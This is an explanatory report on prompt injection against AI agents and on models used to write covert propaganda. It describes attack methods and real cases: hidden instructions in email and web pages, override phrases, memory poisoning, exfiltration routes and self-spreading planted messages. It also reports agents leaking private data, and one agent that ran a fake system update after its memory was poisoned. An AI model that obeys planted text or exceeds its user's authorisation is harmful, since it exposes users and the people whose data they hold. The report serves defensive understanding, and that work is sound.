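# Prompt injection and propaganda generation: two security concerns raised by large language models

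## The two concerns and the terms they need

A large language model (a model, for short) is a program trained on text that continues whatever text it receives, one token at a time. A token is a word or part of one. Companies have built chatbots, email assistants and programming tools on these models, which has raised two security concerns. In prompt injection, text from an untrusted source makes a model depart from what its user or developer wants. In propaganda generation, someone uses a model to write material meant to sway the public towards a sponsor's goals. Both concerns arise because models receive instructions and produce output as text. They involve different attackers, so defences against them have to do different things.

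### One case of each

Researchers at PromptArmor, a security company, tested the AI assistant in Superhuman, an email program, by asking it to summarise recent mail in an inbox that contained a message with planted instructions. The assistant fetched the last hour's messages, including the planted one, and sent the contents of other messages to a web form the attacker controlled. According to PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* (2026), the leaked mail included financial, legal and medical information, and a single response contained parts of more than 40 emails. The user did not need to open the planted message. PromptArmor told Superhuman on 5 December 2025, and Superhuman switched off the vulnerable features three days later. PromptArmor published its account in January, after further fixes.

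That was a demonstration, but by October 2026 criminals were trying something similar. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research by the security company Barracuda on a phishing message that carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. Those instructions could lead the assistant to present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The case is good evidence that attackers have taken up the method, but it gives little indication of how often the method works.

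In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described a case of propaganda generation by a group of accounts that it had banned and that likely originated in China. The operators wrote their requests in Simplified Chinese and asked for short comments in English, posing as Americans from a variety of backgrounds. One theme was that data centres for AI push up household electricity bills. Accounts that were probably fake posted the comments on X next to links to genuine news stories about the power grid. For another audience, the operators posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, and as workers, students and mothers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that most of the posts got little or no engagement. OpenAI has a stake because the campaign attacked its industry, though this gives it little reason to understate the campaign's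 effect. Outsiders cannot read the banned accounts' conversations.

### One sequence of tokens

A model reads everything it has to work from as a single sequence of tokens, the context window, with no separate channels for instructions and material. In an email assistant, the sequence typically opens with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions on what the product is, which tools the assistant has, and what it should leave alone. The user's request comes next, followed by any mail the assistant has fetched. The model then adds its answer to the end of the same sequence, with each new token depending on those before it.

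Developers use labels called role tags to show where each part of a model's input, such as the system prompt, the user's message or outside material, begins and ends. The tags also indicate each part's authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) describe the intended ranking in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. The system prompt outranks the user's message, and the model should use material from tools only as information. It should therefore treat an order inside a web page only as a fact about the page.

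Conventional software is built with this kind of separation. A mail program receives the body of a message through one interface and the user's clicks through another, so it does not ordinarily treat text in the message as a click. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) contrast this with systems built on models, which keep all their inputs in one memory with separators between them. The separators are also tokens, and nothing in the sequence enforces the ranking, so the model has to learn it in training.

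The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that common countermeasures overlay the ideas of instruction and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the ...". This describes how models are built. Trained models do often ignore planted instructions, but this learned behaviour can fail on wording that the training did not cover.

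### How an agent works

A model that only answers questions changes nothing outside the conversation until someone acts on the answer. An agent is a model connected to tools, which it uses in a loop. The model reads the context window and writes a tool call, a short text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. Ordinary software around the model then executes the call, for instance by searching an inbox, opening a web page or running a command, and adds the output, called the tool result, to the context window. The model reads the longer context and writes either another call or a final answer, which ends the loop. Wang and colleagues divide the loop into six steps, two of which some agents skip: looking up documents in a database and writing out reasoning before the tool call.

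The loop makes agents useful because each choice can take the result of the last one into account. It also means that a stranger's text, once fetched, becomes part of the sequence from which the model writes its next call, and can influence later calls too.

PromptArmor also tested Superhuman Go, an agent that could read web pages and search connected services such as the user's email. A user looking at a page of product reviews asked whether anything in the inbox would help in answering the negative ones. The agent read the page, searched the mail and replied, and each step was reasonable. But the page contained planted instructions and the mail contained quarterly financial figures. With both in the same context window, the agent leaked the figures in its reply. PromptArmor was much less worried about a similar flaw in Grammarly's writing tool, because the assistant there appeared to process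 only the open document and the user's questions, so private data and a stranger's text would seldom be in the context window together.

The first Superhuman leak required a weakness in the surrounding program as well as a misled model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes regularly on prompt injection, identified the root cause as a rule in that program that left one outside address open.

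Wang and colleagues sort an agent's inputs by how much the agent can trust them. They treat the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, and tool results as untrusted because the agent does not control their sources. Document databases and training data fall in between. Most researchers assume they are safe, though some have studied attacks that start there.

### Attack surface and threat model

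The attack surface of a system is the set of points where an attacker can get something into or out of it. A chatbot that reads only what its user types has one entry point, the text box. An agent's attack surface includes everything its tools can fetch. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, database records and responses from other programs, and stresses that the attacker doesn't need access to the conversation, only a way to place text where the agent will look.

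Such places are easy to find. Barracuda's examples, reported by Mascellino, include an invoice with a hidden request to change a supplier's payment details, a CV with hidden text asking a screening tool for top marks, and online documentation that could lead a coding assistant to add a line that steals login details. Connecting another tool enlarges the attack surface even if the model doesn't change.

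A threat model states what one assumes the attacker wants, knows and can access. *CounterSteer* (2026), a proposed defence for agents, gives an unusually explicit one. It assumes that the user is benign and that the attacker controls only the content that reaches the model through tool results. The attacker cannot alter the system prompt, the user's message or the tool descriptions, or run code on the machines that serve the model. The attacker succeeds by making the agent call a tool the attacker has chosen, or by getting chosen content into a targeted part of a legitimate call. If planted text only leaks into some other legitimate call, the evaluation reports the leak but does not count it as a compromise.

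The line could reasonably be drawn elsewhere, which would give the same defence a different score. Assumptions about what the attacker knows matter just as much. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes attackers who have the model's internal weights from those who can only send it queries and read the replies. It also distinguishes attackers who know the user's exact task, down to file names and addresses, from those who must write something that works for any task. A defence may hold against an attacker with neither the weights nor the task details but fail against a better-informed one, so a percentage of successful attacks means little unless the reader knows which attacker it describes.

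Security engineers also sort attackers' goals by what they damage. An attack damages integrity if it makes a system do the wrong thing, confidentiality if it makes the system leak data, and availability if it stops the system from working. Of the 37 papers on attacks that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 30 aimed at integrity, four at confidentiality and two at availability. The Superhuman leak would count under confidentiality. The count of four somewhat understates the danger to confidentiality, because attacks that steal data increasingly begin by hijacking the agent's actions, according to the same survey.

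### Attacker and victim

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider and the agent holds the user's permissions, so the agent can read mail that the attacker cannot. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) compares this with a long-known problem in computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone without authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The NCSC makes the same comparison and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The attack harms the user and often other people whose letters and records the user holds. In direct prompt injection, users type the attack themselves to override the developer's instructions, so the target is the developer.

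In propaganda generation, an operator with an account asks for comments and the model supplies them as designed, so there is no confused deputy. The text then reaches its victims through channels outside the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that people who misuse models typically combine them with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different points in their work. The attack surface is then a comment thread, a news feed or an editor's inbox. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes Iranian operators who posted social media comments and also used seven fake journalist identities to pitch articles to online publications, with ChatGPT polishing the text. The comments drew little attention, but one outlet that carried the articles had nearly 2 million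 followers on Facebook.

The intended victim is the public, which is deceived about who is addressing it even when every sentence in a comment is true. These campaigns can also harm particular people. The operators in OpenAI's June case asked for insults against Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a campaign that put copied articles on the website of a supposed expert institute, some under the names of real academics who had not written them.

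| | Prompt injection against an agent | Propaganda generation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | An outsider with no access to the conversation | The user |
| What the attacker controls | Some of the text that tools bring in | The requests, and whatever happens to the output afterwards |
| Whose wishes the model carries out | The outsider's | The user's |
| Who bears the harm | The user, and people whose data the user holds | The public, and people whom the output attacks or impersonates |
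| What a defence asks of the model | To keep to the user's task | To decline some of the user's tasks |

The two concerns can overlap. An outsider can plant text that makes an assistant repeat propaganda to its user, who is then both the user and part of the public that the propaganda is meant to reach.

### Obeying the user and refusing the user

The two concerns conflict in the last row of the table. To counter prompt injection, makers have to train a model to obey its user (within the developer's instructions) over anything it reads during a task, but to counter propaganda, they have to train the same model to refuse some of its user's requests. Both kinds of training have visible effects. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan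 an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. In the June case, ChatGPT refused to produce inflammatory or personal attacks on Li Ying but wrote the comments about electricity bills.

The unevenness makes sense because a request to plan a smear campaign reveals its purpose, while any resident might want help writing a short complaint about the price of power. The complaint is deceptive because the resident who posts it is invented, and that information isn't in the request the model receives.

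The decisive fact in prompt injection is where a piece of text came from. The software around the model usually has this information and can mark it in the context window, though the model does not always act on the mark. For propaganda generation, the decisive facts are who the user is and where the text will appear, which are mostly outside the window and which the user can lie about. Prompts sometimes contain clues, as when the Russian operators prompted in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide linguistic signs that they were Russian. But a single request for a comment often contains no such clue, so a company has to look across many conversations, and at the social media posts themselves, to see what the comments are for.

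The two concerns also differ in whether the user wants the safeguard to work. The user, the developer and the model's maker all want a prompt injection to fail, so a developer can ask the user to confirm a risky step. With propaganda, the user is working against the safeguard, so asking for confirmation achieves nothing. The operators in both the Chinese and the Russian cases connected through VPNs, services that disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not allow access from either country.

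Progress on one concern therefore need not carry over to the other. A model that ignored every planted instruction would still write comments for invented people, and refusing every political request would not prevent a model from forwarding its user's mail to a stranger. The two demands are compatible in principle, since a developer can rank its own rules above the user's instructions, and the user's instructions above any text that tools bring in. Prompt injection breaks this ranking by giving a stranger's text the user's authority, which no sensible person wants. It is harder to decide when the developer's rules should override the user, because persuasion is a normal part of public life and an honest campaigner may ask for exactly the paragraph that someone running a fake account wants.

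## What prompt injection is and how it differs from jailbreaking

### Where the name came from

Preamble, an AI safety start-up, found the weakness while using OpenAI's model GPT-3 to sort text into categories, and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. OpenAI acknowledged the report within half an hour, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble kept the exchange private until 22 September. It called the weakness "command injection", as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining prompt injection*.

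The Twitter user @himbodhisattva was the first to use the term "prompt injection" publicly, on 13 May 2022. The tweet asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to something like SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command, and called the idea "a prompt-injection attack". Willison, who proposed the same name that September and often gets credit for it, has since acknowledged that the tweet came four months earlier.

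The problem became widely known in September 2022. On the 5th, researchers at Preamble submitted *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022). On the 11th, Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted examples on Twitter. The next day, Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and argued that it was a security flaw in any software built this way.

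Goodside's first example was a translation program. The developer wrote one fixed sentence asking GPT-3 to translate the following text from English to French, and the program added whatever the user typed. Goodside typed a sentence telling the model to ignore the directions above and give a mocking phrase as its translation. GPT-3 should have translated that sentence into French, but it printed the mocking phrase. Goodside then added a warning to the developer's part that the text might contain directions designed to trick the model, and GPT-3 printed the phrase again. In both cases, GPT-3 followed directions in text that the developer had meant it only to translate.

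On 15 September Twitter users did the same to a live product. Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs, ran a GPT-3 bot that answered tweets about remote work with general praise for remote work. Users made the bot print nonsense and threaten to overthrow the president. One user got it to disclose its instructions to respond "with a positive attitude towards remote work in the 'we' form". Hundreds of people tried this before the bot shut down, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022).

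In November 2022, Perez and Ribeiro's *Ignore Previous Prompt* named two attacks that pranksters had already used. Goal hijacking makes the model print a phrase the attacker chose, and prompt leaking makes it print the developer's instructions. Perez and Ribeiro added short handwritten attacks to 35 sample prompts from OpenAI's website. At the best settings, 58.6% of hijacking attempts and 23.6% of leaking attempts succeeded. The most capable version of GPT-3 was also the easiest to hijack, since attacks on each of the four weaker versions succeeded no more than 30.5% of the time. These models are four years old and the percentages are out of date, but they showed that the attack needed no technical skill.

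### Direct and indirect injection

The 2022 attacks described so far were all direct. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attack could also arrive in material that an application retrieves. They called this indirect prompt injection.

A prompt injection is direct if the user wrote the injected text and indirect if a third party did. How the text reached the model is a less reliable guide, because users often give the model text that someone else wrote. In October 2023, Goodside made an image that looked like a blank white square but contained off-white words, which led GPT-4 to mention a sale at a cosmetics shop. If an unsuspecting user had uploaded that image, the injection would have been indirect, because Goodside wrote the words.

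Researchers have focused more on indirect injection as models have gained tools. Most of the earlier attack papers that Wang and colleagues surveyed concern direct injection, while most of those on agents concern indirect injection.

### Jailbreaking and other neighbouring problems

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its maker has trained it to refuse. By March 2024 so many people were calling this prompt injection that Willison wrote an essay against the usage, now part of the series *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025). He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application, which works because the application joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt. Without that combination, he argues, there is no prompt injection. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into the model.

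*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, makes nearly the same distinction, based on whether the prompt contains a developer's instructions. In its example, a user who types a malicious request directly into a model without such instructions is attempting a jailbreak, while a user who enters the same request into a developer's template, so that the model abandons the developer's task, is carrying out a prompt injection.

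Taken literally, this test would classify most jailbreaks of commercial chatbots as injections, because those products place a system prompt before anything the user types. A better test is whose rule the attack breaks. A jailbreak breaks a restriction that the maker trained into the model, while a prompt injection overrides the instructions that the developer or user gave for the task. Some attacks do both. Willison's example is ChatGPT's image generator. Some of its restrictions on what it would draw were written into a system prompt, so overriding the prompt also removed a safety rule.

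Security bodies have not settled on this division. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used threat catalogues, OWASP's list for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Both attacks do use crafted text to change what a model does. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* at first classed jailbreaking the same way but later abandoned that view.

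Distinguishing prompt injection from jailbreaking matters in practice because a defence against one may be useless against the other. A filter trained on known jailbreaks might stop a user who asks for a napalm recipe in the form of a grandmother's bedtime story. Willison observes that the same filter could still let through an email asking an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger. That request is ordinary, and it is harmful only because it comes from the wrong person.

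System prompt extraction has an even closer historical tie to prompt injection. *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), a survey, defined prompt injection as extracting or manipulating a system prompt, following Perez and Ribeiro's pair of attacks. But extraction occurs whenever an attacker obtains the developer's instructions, and prompt injection is only one way to do that. If a chatbot that hasn't been instructed to keep its instructions secret reveals them to a user who asks, that is extraction without injection. The survey reports an experiment in which five handwritten prompts extracted instructions more than 60% of the time from every model tested, including GPT-4. Extraction is often a first step because an attacker who knows the instructions can more easily find wording that gets around them.

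Training-data poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection. An attacker places text where a company will collect it for training, and the training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A prompt injection leaves the weights unchanged and works only while the planted text is in the context window. If the model still misbehaves when restarted without that text, the source is in the weights. The restart must also exclude any notes the agent has saved, since these can bring planted text back into the window weeks later. Wang and colleagues group poisoned training data and poisoned document databases together as supply-chain prompt injection. This test separates the two, because a model reads a database while it works, and deleting the planted document ends the attack.

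Finally, prompt injection differs from plain false information. If a user asks an assistant which of two kettles is quieter, and the assistant relies on a review that contains false claims about noise, the user gets a wrong answer, but the assistant still did the job it was given. The test is whether the text changed the task or only the facts the assistant used to do it. A review that made the assistant recommend a kettle regardless of noise, or open the user's mail, would have changed the task. This test works well for questions and answers, but less well when the user's permission itself depends on a fact.

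### Two definitions and the cases that divide them

The most common definition of prompt injection is an instruction hidden in data. "Hidden" here means placed among the data, whether or not a person could see it. Rijo's explainer uses a version of this definition, in which a model obeys text it should have read as data. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, also used a version in October 2025, when he described attackers hiding malicious instructions in websites and emails.

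A rival definition, based on effect, is that prompt injection is any untrusted text that makes an agent act outside what the user authorised. Wang and colleagues come close to this when they describe untrusted inputs that hijack an agent's behaviour. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) go further in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* and reject the first definition. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting.

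| Case | Is there an instruction in the data? | Does the agent exceed what the user authorised? |
|---|---|---|
| A CV with hidden text asking for top marks | Yes | Yes, if it complies |
| An academic paper with hidden text asking for a good review | Yes | Yes, if it complies |
| A project file whose instructions the user wants followed | Yes | No |
| An email that falsely reports an approval and gives no command | No | Yes, if it acts on the claim |

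In the job application, the request is in white text on a white background, so the recruiter cannot see it. It meets both definitions of prompt injection because the recruiter wanted only an assessment of the candidate. If the hidden text instead listed qualifications the applicant lacks and asked for nothing, it would be dishonest, but it would be ordinary false information rather than prompt injection. Hiding the text helps the applicant avoid being caught, but neither definition requires it.

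In 2025, some academic papers were found to contain hidden instructions telling AI systems to review them favourably. Four of the attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected study attacks meant to change an AI reviewer's score. Both definitions again count the hidden text as an injection, because a reviewer who asks a model for an assessment has not asked for a favourable one. If the journal forbids reviewers to use AI, an author could say that the hidden text only affects people who are breaking the rules. That might affect how much blame the author deserves, but it doesn't change what the text does to the model. It does show a gap in the second definition, which depends only on the user's wishes, even when the journal never authorised the user to delegate the review.

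The two definitions give different results for a project file that tells a coding agent how to build and test the software. Programmers often keep such a file and want the agent to follow it. The agent reads it through a tool, just as it reads a web page, so by the first definition the file is full of injections. Adding the word "malicious", as Stuckey did, gives the right answer but requires a judgment about malice, which often isn't visible in the text. An order to run a script may be normal in one project and an attack in another. The second definition handles the case better. The user authorised the agent to follow building instructions, which covers running the tests but not sending the user's passwords to an outside address, even if both orders are in the same file. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the same point about an agent's memory and about skill files (written instructions an agent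 loads for a particular kind of task), since both exist to give instructions.

In the reverse case, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. Refund requests are normal business mail, so a defence needs to check whether the approval is real rather than look for commands.

They tested this with 4,200 pairs of emails to an assistant that could send replies. The emails in each pair differed by only one clause, which either claimed authority, for example by stating that company policy had already authorised the assistant to reply, or merely said that an automated reply would be fine. Two prompt injection detectors had to identify the emails claiming authority. They scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These scores are weaker evidence against the detectors than they seem, because the detectors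 were built to catch openly hostile wording and weren't given the user's request. No program could determine from the email alone whether the claim was true.

When the user had asked only for a summary, an assistant running on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of the neutral ones. The false claim made only about four percentage points of difference, so most of the unauthorised replies resulted from the model's failure to keep to its user's request rather than from the claim.

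Read literally, the second definition also counts the neutral emails as prompt injections, although nobody attacked anyone. Willison describes a similar accident, in which someone asked a system that searched software documentation about the meaning of life. The closest match it retrieved was a sample instruction to pretend to be a witty gerbil, and that instruction shaped the answer. Willison calls this an accidental injection, but a security team would want to count it separately from attacks.

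The second definition also leaves out direct injection, because a user who attacks an application has authorised the result. In Goodside's translation example, the output went against the developer's wishes. The definition therefore has to cover what the developer authorised as well as what the user authorised, and it has to require a deliberate attack. With these changes, it includes the false approval and excludes the project file, which matches what most people worry about when they give an agent access to their mail.

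The first definition gives a filter something to search for, and it fits the many attacks that contain a plain command. The second is harder to apply because reading the suspect text isn't enough. One also has to know what the user asked for, what the developer allowed, and sometimes whether a department head really approved a refund. In cases like the refund, prompt injection overlaps with ordinary fraud, and a human clerk who got the same email and had no way to check it could make the same mistake.

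## How a planted instruction takes over an agent

### One request, step by step

Suppose an office manager asks an email assistant to summarise the day's mail and file the invoices. The assistant can read the inbox, search and save the manager's files, and send mail from the manager's account. Of the day's nine messages, three contain invoices, five are routine, and the last is from a stranger who poses as the firm's accountant and asks for the latest bank statements to be sent to an address outside the firm. If the attack works, the assistant runs through its loop five times.

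| Pass | New text in the context window | What the model writes next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's instructions and the manager's request | A call to fetch today's mail |
| 2 | Nine messages, including the stranger's | A call to save the three invoices |
| 3 | Confirmation that the invoices are saved | A call to search the files for bank statements |
| 4 | The bank statements | A call to send them to the outside address |
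| 5 | Confirmation that the mail has gone | The summary the manager asked for |

The first two passes go as they should. The stranger's message enters the context window because the assistant has to read it to summarise it. The mistake comes in the third pass. With the invoices filed, the model should write the summary and mention that someone has asked for bank statements. Instead, it treats the stranger's request as part of its own task and writes a call to look for the statements.

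In the six-step loop that Wang and colleagues describe, this error occurs when the model generates a tool call. The later steps work as designed. The file search returns the statements because the manager is allowed to open them, and the mail program sends them because the manager is allowed to send mail. Neither program receives any information about why the model made the call. The request also suits the job, since an assistant filing invoices has an ordinary reason to open financial records.

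Using one email and no password, the attacker obtains account numbers, balances, and a list of whom the firm pays, when, and how much. That is enough to write a convincing false invoice later. The manager still receives an accurate summary and three correctly filed invoices, and the only trace of the theft may be a message in the sent folder.

Greshake and colleagues built an assistant much like this one for *Not what you've signed up for*, the first systematic demonstration of indirect prompt injection. The assistant ran on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, and had mock tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. The tools returned prepared content and could not reach real systems.

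The team also attacked a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. They put instructions in a part of the page's code that browsers do not display. In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's work. After the user said they were a journalist, Bing Chat got them to give their name and offered a link with the name encoded in it. Opening the link would have sent the name to the attacker. The planted instructions were to persuade the user without raising suspicion, and did not include any topics or techniques.

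These tests showed that the attacks were possible, but they were example conversations and didn't measure how often the attacks succeed. Planted comments could influence the suggestions of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, but were much less effective inside larger programs.

### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. The agent has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker could have written, and it has some way to send data out. The office manager's assistant meets all three, and removing any one of them would save the bank statements:

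- If the assistant can't open the folder that holds the statements, it has nothing to send. (The mail itself is still private data, and still at risk.)
- If the assistant reads only text that the manager wrote, the stranger's request never reaches the model.
- If the assistant can draft mail but not send it, and has no other way to pass data outside, the model may still collect the statements, but they stay inside the firm.

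In the last case, the model is still deceived, but the theft fails. Blocking the route by which data leaves is therefore an attractive defense, especially for email assistants, which need private data to be useful and are designed to read strangers' text. Willison lists 14 products with this kind of flaw between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. The companies fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking that route.

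Leaks are hard to block because an agent can send data out in so many ways. It can request a web address that contains the data, load an image from such an address, or show the user a link to click. In Greshake and colleagues' tests, even a search query could carry the stolen name. Willison also describes PromptArmor's demonstration against Antigravity, Google's programming environment. A web page that looked like a technical guide contained instructions in type one pixel high. Google's Gemini model collected passwords and code from the user's project, then had a second agent send the data to the attacker's site through a browser.

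Users can also create the combination themselves by connecting tools that are harmless separately. Sometimes a single tool provides the whole combination. GitHub's official connector for agents could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and could publish proposed changes where an outsider could see them.

Willison's conditions cover only data theft. If an agent can delete files or make payments, a stranger's text can cause harm through it even when the agent has no access to private data and no separate way to send data out. The conditions also don't all have to hold in the same session, because many agents keep notes that carry over to later sessions.

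### Persistence and spread

Suppose the stranger's message also gets the assistant to save a note saying that bank statements go to the outside accountant every month. If the manager deletes the message, the note remains. A month later, the note enters the context window as the assistant's own record, which a model has more reason to trust than a stranger's email.

In one test by Greshake and colleagues, planted text made their mock assistant save part of the attack in its notes. After a reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the previous conversation. It then read the note and followed the attacker's instructions again. In another test, a compromised assistant fetched new instructions from the attacker's server before it answered each request, so the attacker could change the goal at any time.

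Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a slower version. Through ordinary messages on Discord, a chat service, a user without special privileges gradually filled the long-term memory of an agent called OpenClaw with notes it trusted. Eventually the agent ranked this user's requests above its own rules and ran a fake system update that gave the user control of the machine. It had refused the same command before the notes built up. Check Point Research distinguishes this from prompt injection because the attack worked by slowly rewriting the agent's memory. It is still a prompt injection by the definition based on effect, since untrusted messages led the agent to do something its owner hadn't authorised.

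Planted text can also spread. In Greshake and colleagues' mock email program, the assistant read a planted message, looked up the user's contacts and sent the message on to them, where other assistants could read it and do the same. If each compromised assistant writes to *n* new people, and a fraction *p* of them have an assistant that reads the message and complies, each case produces *np* further cases. If *n* is 50 and *p* is 1%, each case produces half a new case on average, and the worm dies out. If *p* is 4%, each case produces two, and the number of new cases doubles each round until the worm runs out of new contacts. A low success rate against any one assistant is therefore less reassuring when assistants can write to each other.

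A planted instruction has a shorter path when agents share work. If the office assistant copies a planted request into the summary it passes to a bookkeeping agent, the bookkeeping agent receives the request from an agent it works with instead of an unknown source. Two of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected examine groups of agents that communicate this way.

Worms have already reached agents' software, though by a different mechanism. GlassWorm, which Check Point Research also describes, uses invisible characters to hide in programmers' add-ons and has copied itself into packages of agent tools in more than 150 code repositories. It is ordinary malicious code that benefits from people's enthusiasm for connecting agents to new tools, but it does not need to deceive a model to spread.

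### How researchers construct attacks

In 23 of the 37 papers, the planted text comes from human judgment or simple rules. Researchers wrote it by hand in 16 of these, often relying on models' tendency to favour instructions that sound authoritative or come late in the context window. Another model wrote it in three. The other four put instructions into unusual formats, such as encoded characters or the layout of a document, which a filter may pass as harmless but a model can still interpret.

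The other 14 papers use automated search. The attacker first chooses an output, such as a call that sends a file to a certain address, and a program looks for text that makes the model likely to produce it. The program tries to minimise −log *p*(*y* | *c*, *x*), where *y* is the desired output, *c* is the rest of the context window and *x* is the planted text. Six papers assume that the attacker has the model's weights, so the program can calculate which changes to the tokens of *x* would help most, make one, and repeat. In the other eight, the program doesn't use the weights. It tries many versions of the text, keeps those that get closest to the goal, and varies them again. Search can produce strings that are meaningless to humans, so a person checking the page may not recognise them as instructions.

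Of the papers, 17 study direct injection and 20 study indirect injection. An outsider could carry out most of the attacks, since 28 of the 37 need no access to the model's internals. Wang and colleagues warn that developers still test defences mainly on handwritten text, so a defence may look strong only because nobody has searched for text that defeats it.

### Demonstrations against real products

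The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, found in June 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's mail and documents. According to the blog Hive Security, the attacker sends an email that the recipient doesn't have to open. Copilot reads it while summarising the mailbox, gathers files from the company's storage and from Teams, its chat service, and sends them to the attacker's server. The attack met all three of Willison's conditions. The blog calls it the first such attack on a product in general use that required no click. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, which measures how bad an attack could be, not whether anyone other than researchers carried one out.

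In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four attacks on agents that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026, ranging from a hijacked browser assistant to poisoned memory. For the browser attack, Manifold Security examined Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Anthropic's model Claude act in a user's browser. The extension ran any of nine built-in tasks when it registered a click, without checking that a person had clicked. Another extension could forge the click with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's mail, documents and calendar. If the user had let Claude act without asking, this would happen silently.

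That attack isn't strictly a prompt injection, because the attacker forges a click instead of planting text. But it does the same damage, and training the model to ignore planted instructions would not prevent it. Constantin attributes all four attacks to giving a model access to a user's mail, calendar and memory and the power to act on them, which makes its mistakes exploitable.

In August, The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) reported a similar weakness in Amazon's coding agent. Content planted in a project folder could trigger the theft of sensitive data once a user opened the folder and sent the agent a message. Check Point Research describes a controlled test in which one calendar invitation led Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, to leak its user's saved passwords.

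### Attempts on the open web

Counts of planted text show what people are trying outside researchers' demonstrations. The most thorough count is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 telltale phrases, added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, and checked the matches, partly by hand. About half were false alarms, such as articles on prompt injection. They confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. In the web archive alone, roughly eight pages in every million contained planted instructions.

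Sites' own operators planted 81% of the instructions in the archive, and most of the instructions are not crimes. The most common template is a request for a model to return random numbers, and thousands of other instructions are meant to protect a site's content or make visiting bots reveal themselves. About 1,500 are meant to improve someone's reputation, a practice that belongs with planted propaganda. Just 54 templates account for 95% of cases, which suggests that people copied instructions more often than they invented them. The small number of templates may also reflect the method, since a search for known phrases will miss a carefully disguised attack.

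Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions work, in 5,200 trials where 13 models had to summarise pages containing them. Smaller models given a page as plain text complied in up to 8% of trials. When the models received the page with its structure intact, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. The structure helps because it can show the model that a sentence was in a hidden comment. Converting the page to plain text removes that information.

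Google scanned the same public archive, first by searching for known phrases, then with its Gemini model, and finally with human reviewers. In April 2026 it reported that the malicious category had grown by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute number, so the rise could be from a very small base. Most of what it found was pranks, promotion and requests for AI agents to stay away. Instructions to steal data or delete files were rarer and crude, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. The archive excludes most social media and all email.

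Several other figures come from companies that sell protection against these attacks. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described 12 cases and classified everything its systems had detected by the attacker's apparent aim. The most common aim was to make the model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 does not give the total behind these percentages. Its most elaborate case, from December 2025, was a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses" that contained 24 attempts to make an automated reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on a reviewing system in actual use.

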